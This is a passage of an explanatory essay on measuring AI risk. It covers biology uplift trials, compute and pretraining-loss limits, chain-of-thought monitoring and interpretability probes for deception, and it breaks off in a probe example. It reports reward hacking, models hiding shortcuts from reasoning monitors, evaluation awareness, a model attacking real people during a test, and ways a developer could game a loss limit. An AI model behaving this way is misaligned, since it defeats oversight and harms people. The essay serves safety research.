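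The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In the model, the probability of at least some benefit was 85.5 per cent. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome, but it uses far more of the evidence. Together, the results suggest a modest benefit for novices and make a very large one on such tasks unlikely.

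That conclusion doesn't extend to everyone who might misuse a model. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, so it did not test whether participants could obtain them. Participants performed separate steps and never had to combine them into one project. Trained biologists might also gain more from a model, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

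The trial's results also came out after newer models had replaced the ones it tested. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, by which time Anthropic had moved from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. A larger trial would probably take even longer. Developers can rerun a question-and-answer test on each new model within a day, but once every model passes, the informative evidence has to come from trials, and their results arrive too late for the decision they were needed for.

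### Anthropic's decisions in 2026

Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, concerns help with known weapons, and its higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1. According to an outside review by MCNAIR, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1, from the same month, had not reached CB-2. In November, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

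Inexpensive tests have already served their purpose for CB-1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published in June, still included the Virology Capabilities Test among its CB-1 evaluations, but another high score changes nothing if the company already assumes that the model has crossed the threshold.

The decision on CB-2 depends on much more than a score, including how Anthropic words the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording described a model that assists moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The newer wording requires a model that could in effect replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to meet, because a model could greatly help such a team without replacing the best specialists. In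 June, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it fell short of CB-2.

The evidence for Mythos 5.2 included an exercise in which people used the model on difficult research problems, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that the participants' reports would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature of little relevance and overestimated how new its ideas were.

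These results support the view that the model saves experts a lot of time but can't yet replace their judgement. They are partly estimates and opinions, though, and the forecasts made before Hong and colleagues' trial show that informed estimates in this area can be far off.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't reached CB-2, but complains that Anthropic hasn't explained what result would have changed its decision. Mowshowitz also doubts that such exercises will catch a sudden change in advance, because each model does modestly better than the last until somebody finds a way around the remaining weaknesses. This objection is serious because the exercise measures what people achieve with the methods they know at the time. If poor judgement is the main obstacle, a better way of combining the model with human experts or other software could remove that obstacle after release, without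 any change to the model.

In reviewing the decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR pointed out that Anthropic depends heavily on evaluations that people have to run. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. More automated tests would be faster, but they too would mostly measure the first link in the chain.

Anthropic handles the remaining doubt mainly by restricting access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. This makes an error about CB-2 less dangerous, but only to the extent that the safeguards and vetting are effective.

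Safeguards also block legitimate research. In August 2026, Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's safeguards to reduce false alarms, cutting the number of blocked biology requests by about 85 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The safeguards still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons.

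No test of a model can show what its users intend. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development". Scientists already have much of the skill and access that novices lack, so a model's knowledge may matter more for them than it did for the students in Hong and colleagues' laboratory.

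## Limits on training compute and pretraining loss

A biology test can only be run on a finished model, and a laboratory trial takes months more. Lawmakers wanted a measure available earlier, so they chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10^26.

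A developer can calculate training compute before training begins. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A planned model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. The calculation doesn't require test questions, and the model can't lower the result by deliberately underperforming.

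Lawmakers care about whether a model could cause serious harm. Training compute is a proxy for that, based on the assumption that dangerous models take more compute to train than harmless ones.

### What the two laws count

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Computing that counts | Pretraining, fine-tuning, generating synthetic data and other work meant to improve the model before deployment | The original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes |
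| Duties above the threshold | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft | Publish a report before releasing the model, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers |
| Exceptions | The Commission can add a model below the threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk | None for single models, but developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks |

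Both laws use their thresholds to decide which models people must examine more closely, not to forbid training larger ones, so some errors are tolerable. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer does some unnecessary work. A dangerous model below the threshold is a bigger problem, because its developer may have no duty to look for the danger. The Commission has the power to add models in order to cover such cases, but it has to know about them first.

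### Leading models below 10^26 operations

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates had typically been too high. Developers can easily calculate their training compute, but they usually keep it secret, so it can be hard for anyone else to check.

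The disclosure's legal implications depend on what Anthropic counted. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish has since clarified that the figure includes training after pretraining. The models below 10^26 therefore seem to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. If the figure had covered only pretraining, reinforcement learning could have pushed some of them over California's threshold. They can still be above the European threshold, and are more likely to be if the figure leaves out the compute Anthropic used for synthetic data.

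Anthropic as a company may still have duties in California. Someone replying to backslashN pointed out that "most" does not rule out the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. One such model makes its developer subject to the law, but the law requires the pre-release report only for models above that threshold.

McCandlish similarly said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss capable models and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation more credible.

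A fixed threshold weakens over time because developers find ways to get more from the same amount of compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a model that needed 10^26 operations with 2019 methods and data would need about 2.3 × 10^24 with those from 2025, less than a quarter of the European threshold. That is a long extrapolation, since the experiment's largest training runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of California's threshold.

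backslashN worries about international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a smaller, unmonitored cluster might now be enough to train a dangerous model. The worry is reasonable, but a count for one model leaves out the many experiments behind its design. McCandlish still considers computing an essential resource for AI research. A developer's total computing may therefore reveal more than the size of any one training run.

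### How developers measure pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how poorly the model predicts text it did not see in training. Unlike training compute, this loss reflects improvements in data and methods as well as the size of the training run.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token, and that the model has received "I" and must predict the other three:

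| Correct next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| really | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| like | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| chocolate | 0.125 | 2.079 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 1.386. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

Perplexity is e^L, which is 4 in this example, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. Lower values are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

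### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using this measure to slow AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and called for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone, when a new limit would apply. One example is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

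OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed sample of its own source code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the main values and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. The perplexities in the third column follow from the formula:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
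| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown, but expected to transform the field |

Pachocki bases his case on two observations. The first is that models soon master any given benchmark, but the same loss scale has been usable for years, and new abilities have kept appearing as the loss fell. The second is that progress has sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. When OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one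 after another in a single internal chat thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and doubts that work on monitoring would keep up.

A limit on loss would also apply to models that a developer never releases, which matters because the strongest models are often internal. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's loss curve ends with three unreleased models, and the one from November is much more capable than Fable 5.2.

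Pachocki names four weaknesses:

- **Developers' numbers aren't comparable.** Each developer uses its own text, and even on the same text, the result depends on how a model divides it into tokens. If a model gives each half of a word a probability of 0.5, its average loss per token is 0.693. A model that treats the word as one token and gives it a probability of 0.25 predicts the word equally well, but its loss per token is 1.386.
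- **The loss doesn't show what a model can do.** It is useful only if one expects new abilities to follow when it falls, and nobody knows which ones.
- **It misses progress after pretraining.** Reasoning step by step makes models far more capable without lowering this number.
- **Nobody knows the lowest possible loss.** Some text is unpredictable even for a perfect model. If the minimum were 0.65, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.3, the same step would remove about an eighth.

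Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would stop the measure from depending on how a model splits text into tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect that an outside body could fairly easily create a shared test text. The milestone for lowering the limit is harder to check than the loss. Software can confirm that a loss is above 0.70, but deciding whether people can monitor AI behaviour well enough to lower the limit takes judgement, unless the milestone is itself a proxy.

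### Lower loss without greater capability

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. Part of the evidence comes from combining OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges the results of many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures:

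| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and the loss of the underlying model doesn't reflect this training. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table, yet it scores 12 points below o3. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, so a gradually tightening limit would stop the weaker model first. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but different scores, at 130, 133 and 140.

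Loss is still useful for comparing models whose later training was similar. GPT-4.5, for example, scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither was trained to reason at length. According to Kaplan, a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. A very low loss is therefore a good reason to expect a capable model, but a higher loss doesn't guarantee that a model is less capable, which a limit on loss would have to assume about the models it permits.

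The figures come from models of 2024 and early 2025, when most of OpenAI's progress came from work done after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. A limit would have had little effect in the earlier period, but it could have more now that pretraining is improving again.

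Even so, loss and capability have not accelerated together. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices lack the break in trend seen in OpenAI's losses. Researchers at METR suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain the discrepancy, but they present this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. The break may also be partly an artefact, because OpenAI measured the loss on code and recent models train more heavily on code. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact, but mentions that OpenAI acknowledges it has little held-out data.

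### Making the loss look worse

A limit on loss forbids only models with a low loss, so a developer trying to evade it would want a worse score, unlike most people who cheat on benchmarks. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but it gives every token containing that letter a probability of 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes the model's loss infinite.

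A less conspicuous version would also work. Suppose the limit is 0.75 and a new model has a loss of 0.70 on a test text of 10,000 tokens. The developer trains it to give 20 rare tokens a probability of 10^−20 each. Each of these tokens now adds about 46 to the total loss, and together they raise the average by about 0.09. The measured loss is then 0.79, and the model passes although its other 9,980 predictions are as good as before.

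Auditors could detect this trick by looking at the loss on each token, and Larsen and colleagues suggest that they also read the training code and data. Auditors could then train the model briefly to bring out abilities its developer has hidden. But some changes also have legitimate purposes, so it may be unclear whether they count as cheating. For example, a developer might train a model to predict several tokens at once, divide text into tokens differently, or use data that happens to worsen its predictions on the test text. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan likewise warns that the training set-up and evaluation format can shift the number.

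Developers could also comply honestly and still defeat the purpose of the limit. If they can't lower the loss, they have more reason to improve models through reinforcement learning, perhaps starting from smaller pretrained models. Kaplan considers this potentially more dangerous, because reinforcement learning brings its own alignment problems, such as the reward hacking seen in coding models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call such unused progress an overhang. Other developers could steal or copy the methods while the limit is in place, and capabilities could catch up quickly once somebody lifts or breaks it.

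### How much a limit would slow progress

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), estimated how fast models improve when their pretraining loss stays the same. The data cover 19 reasoning models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download them, released between January 2025 and July 2026. They have between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text from after the models' training data ended, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted a formula of the form

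capability score = a + b × loss + c × release date.

The coefficient c is how much higher a model is expected to score if it comes out a year later and its base model has the same loss. Ivanov estimates c at 6.9 points a year (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so models at a fixed loss improved 52 per cent as fast (interval 35 to 75 per cent). The result was about the same when Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which is some evidence against the objection that OpenAI's use of code distorts the results.

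If the estimate carried over to the leading closed models, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov is unsure that it does. Under a limit, developers would move people and compute from pretraining to later training, so progress at a fixed loss could be faster than in the past. It could also be slower if later training soon exhausts what a given base model can learn. Some open-weight developers also improve their models by training them on the answers of stronger closed ones, a source of improvement that the leading developers don't have.

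Larsen and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, support a limit anyway, though they prefer other ways of slowing development. The simple version they examined would stop anyone from training a model with a lower pretraining loss than existing models for at least the next few months. They consider it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit. The limit would therefore be incomplete, but they think it could still gain time. An overhang does net harm only if the faster progress after the limit ends outweighs the time gained.

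They also think that a limit on loss is harder to game than a developer's promise to write a viable safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe. This seems right, because a developer that exceeds a numerical limit has to manipulate a measurement to hide it, which leaves evidence in code and data, whereas a weak safety case may contain no false statements. Their support depends on having a reasonable third party to settle disputes, and Pachocki's proposal doesn't name one. They would also like to restrict research on better pretraining methods, so that less unused progress builds up.

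Pachocki's wording allows additions like these, because the limits would be based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan's examples are strong evidence against a limit on loss alone, but a developer who accepts them could still adopt the proposal with a second limit on finished models.

### Broader measures and their cost

Kaplan proposes three measures in place of a single limit on loss: the capabilities of the finished model, its ability to evade safety monitors, and the extent to which AI is accelerating AI research. Each is closer to what people worry about, but harder to check:

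| Measure | How to check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Run the base model on a fixed text | The developer can make the loss look worse, and later training doesn't affect it |
| Capability index | Run many benchmarks on the finished model | Benchmarks become too easy, and a model may refuse or hold back |
| Ability to evade monitors | Give the model tasks it can complete only by getting past a monitor | The result applies to the monitors used, and the model may recognise the test |
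| Acceleration of AI research | Compare actual progress with an estimate of progress without AI | Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI |

A capability index would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, so it corrects the most obvious fault of a limit on loss. But the score depends on how well testers bring out a model's abilities, as the biology tests showed, and better tools can raise it after release without further training. A developer can forecast a planned model's loss fairly well, but has to measure the effects of reinforcement learning afterwards, when it already has the model that the limit was meant to delay.

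Measuring AI's contribution to research requires even more judgement, for example about whether a person or the AI led a piece of work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing among uses. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures. Kaplan wants such evaluators to check the figures for models that outsiders can't use.

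METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests what outsiders would learn from this arrangement. METR had extensive access and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers advance faster. Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Auditors of a loss limit would also need access to confidential code and data to detect manipulation, but they could publish the loss figure, and another auditor with the same model and text could repeat the measurement.

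## Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Pachocki's proposal ties each new limit on loss to how well people can monitor AI behaviour. One of the main ways to do that today is to read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. For example, a coding agent that is about to hard-code the expected answers may first write that the real problem is too hard and that a few special cases will satisfy the tests. Because the chain of thought is ordinary text, a second model can search large amounts of it for such admissions.

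The property that matters is whether the model took a shortcut, and the proxy is whether it wrote about one. Using this proxy assumes that a model that takes shortcuts usually mentions them. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, two judges agreed that 681 runs involved reward hacking. In 404 of these (59.3 per cent), the agent's prose identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. In 291 runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a success. The prose wasn't necessarily private reasoning, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a monitor of reasoning would find.

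Even partial admissions in a model's reasoning are useful. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reported that OpenAI could catch reward hacking by its model o3-mini far better by reading the reasoning than by watching only actions and outputs. GPT-4o, a weaker model, could do this reading. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that OpenAI thinks its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running.

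### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

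| What Google measured | Change during training | What the percentage refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking | Down 61% | How often such terms appeared at the start |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% | How common such features were at the start |
| Hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% | All reward hacks at that stage of training |

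With the penalty, open discussion of shortcuts fell by more than half, but the solutions contained more signs of hacking than before, and the share of hacks that went unmentioned more than tripled. Anyone who saw only the first row, which covers open discussion, would have thought the penalty was a success.

It is easy to misread the 61 per cent as a fall in the number of admitted hacks. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and that their number grew by 26 per cent, like the signs of hacking in the solutions:

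| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

On that assumption, admitted hacks fell by only about 10 per cent, while unmentioned ones quadrupled. Words associated with hacking declined much faster than admissions did, so a monitor that counted suspicious words would have lost more of its value than one that assessed the meaning of the text.

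In a similar run at Google where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it likely that the penalty caused the drop, although the evidence comes from one small run that nobody had designed as an experiment. The 36.4 per cent figure may be too low, because Google could count an unmentioned hack only if something else revealed it.

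### How training separates the text from the conduct

Before the penalty, the model gained nothing by mentioning a shortcut or leaving it out. It tended to write about shortcuts when it was planning to take one, and this made the text informative. A penalty changes what training reinforces. Suppose a coding task is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests only one time in ten. Passing earns 1 point, and any mention of a shortcut costs 1 point:

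| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to solve the task | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |

Without the penalty, training reinforces both kinds of shortcut equally, so the proportion that the model mentions should stay about the same, as it did in Google's comparison run. With the penalty, the two kinds separate in four steps:

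1. The model makes many attempts, and in a few of them it happens to take a shortcut without writing about it.
2. Those attempts pass the tests and avoid the penalty, so they earn the most.
3. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in them, including the silence.
4. After enough repetitions, a lack of admissions is no longer evidence that the model is working honestly.

If each round of training doubled the ratio of unmentioned to mentioned shortcuts, an unmentioned share of 11 per cent would grow to 20 per cent after one round and 33 per cent after two. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone or knowing that the penalty exists.

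A penalty for the shortcut itself, detected in the finished code, would reduce the reward for both kinds of shortcut to 0 and leave the honest attempt with the highest reward. A penalty on the reasoning text can also discourage some shortcuts at first, because in the table an honest attempt earns more than an admitted shortcut. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that light training against a monitor of the reasoning improved the model's behaviour, but with heavier training the model kept hacking and stopped revealing it in its reasoning. A developer who watches only the monitor's alarms can't tell when improvement gives way to concealment, because alarms become less frequent in both cases.

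### Reading the reasoning without training on it

Many researchers concluded that developers should observe a model's reasoning but not train against it. In *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique*, Long quotes Mowshowitz's version of the rule, which is to train only on the final output and never on the method that produced it or the tool used to examine that method. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, called monitoring of reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". Google cites its accidental run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

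The policy makes unwanted behaviour harder to correct. Even if a developer reads in a thousand runs that the model plans to hard-code the answers, the developer can't simply mark those runs down. Lowering the reward whenever a monitor finds an admission is also training on the reasoning, even if the penalty formally applies to the whole run. The developer has to correct the behaviour by other means, such as adding hidden tests, removing leaked answers or writing a check that recognises hard-coded answers in the finished program. These measures take longer than a penalty, and for some shortcuts nobody has a check that works without the reasoning.

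*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science benchmarks, recommends that training "penalize the process, not only the outcome", which conflicts with the policy. It conjectures that models learn to guess and verify because training rewards only a matching final answer, which makes guessing better than giving up and no worse than a proper derivation. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the policy does leave that incentive in place. However, the process on a science question is nearly all written reasoning, whereas a coding agent also takes actions that a developer can check separately. If Google's run is any guide, penalising the written reasoning might remove descriptions of guessing sooner than the guessing itself.

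Training only on answers doesn't fully protect the reasoning either. A model writes its answer as a continuation of its reasoning, so habits rewarded in answers can spread to the reasoning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) gives an example from creative writing. The scoring model did not score the reasoning, but the share of reasoning texts that named the online forum where the writing prompts originated still rose from 1 to 59 per cent. That habit is harmless, but a model that learns not to mention shortcuts in its answers might start to mention them less in its reasoning in the same way.

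### Whether the reasoning reflects what drives the answer

Even without a misplaced penalty, written reasoning can be a poor account of how a model reached its answer. Researchers call it faithful if it matches the computation that the model performed. Davies and Bearman list three ways in which it can fail, each of which needs its own test:

- **The model had already settled on the answer**, and the reasoning only justifies it. Testers add a cue that changes the answer, such as a hint, and look for any mention of it in the reasoning.
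- **The model needs the extra computation, but the words don't describe it.** Testers alter or remove parts of the reasoning and observe whether performance drops as it should.
- **The exact wording carries information that an ordinary reader would miss.** Testers paraphrase the text without changing its apparent meaning and look for a drop in performance.

No leading developer publishes results for all three. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan and colleagues, argues that for most practical purposes overseers don't need full faithfulness, as long as a monitor can tell from the text what it needs to know, such as whether the model is about to cause harm. They found that current models mostly meet this lower standard and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

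Faithfulness and monitorability are separate standards, and evidence for one can mislead people about the other. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined how models reason about security vulnerabilities in software. They measured and altered the model's internal activity, and found evidence that the model represented the relevant information and that this information influenced its output. Yet a monitor did no better than always guessing the most common verdict, even when it had the reference answer.

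Reasoning is most trustworthy when a model can't do the task without it. METR (2025) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which models had to solve difficult science questions while hiding from a monitor which subject they were working on. In the basic version, both Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to hide the subject because they needed to write out the relevant science to find the answer, and the monitor could read it.

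Newer models need to write down less of their reasoning. UK AISI measured how hard a maths problem models can solve without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), earlier models solved problems that would take a strong competition student up to about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. Newer models may therefore no longer need to write out a plan that earlier models had to.

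Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI rates this ability in GPT-6 Astra as "substantially higher" than in two of its predecessors. Cheng points out that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a benchmark of this ability than all the models current in October 2026, and that nobody knew this when Gemini was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Overseers can no longer rely on a model being unable to leave something out of its reasoning, though a model that can do so won't necessarily do it.

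### UK AISI's findings and the 96 per cent

UK AISI published these measurements on December 2, 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* and a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Taylor and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still found this hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words. The researchers had told the models to leave the content out, so the result doesn't show how often models do this unprompted. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

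In 96 per cent of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they had been told about a monitor.

The 96 per cent shows that testers can't treat these runs as the behaviour of a model that suspected nothing. It doesn't show that the model can distinguish tests from real work, because that depends on how often it has the same thought in real use. Suppose half of all runs are tests:

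| Share of real tasks in which the model considers that it is being tested | Chance that a run in which it does so is a test |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 80% | 55% |

The rate in tests is 96 per cent in both cases, but in the first the model recognises tests very well, while in the second it treats almost everything as a possible test.

The 96 per cent figure also doesn't show that the suspicion changed what the model did. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude, which cheema quotes, allow the model to point out that it may be in a test but advise it to behave as if the consequences may be real. A model that followed this advice would act the same whether or not it suspected a test. Anthropic's 43 per cent figure for Mythos 5.2 is closer to measuring an effect on behaviour, because it covers only awareness that affected a choice, but it comes from other tests. The model may also have suspected a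 test in the remaining 4 per cent without writing so. If Anthropic trained the model not to write about tests, the 96 per cent would fall, but testers would have no reason to trust the results more.

What a model writes about being tested may also be a poor explanation of its behaviour. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. They therefore advise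 evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has written that the situation is not real.

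## Detecting deception inside a model

A model can leave things out of its written reasoning, so some researchers look for deception in its internal computation. As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. If a model represents whether its own statement is true, the activations might reveal a lie that isn't apparent from the text. Interpretability research, which studies these representations, offers a way to check for deception directly instead of relying on a proxy.

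### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold τ. It flags a response if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d > τ,

where x₁ to x_d are the activations and w₁ to w_d the weights. If the response has many tokens, the simplest version averages the sum over all of them.

Suppose there are only two activations and four training examples:

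| Label | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Honest | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Deceptive | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Deceptive | 4 | 2 | 2 |

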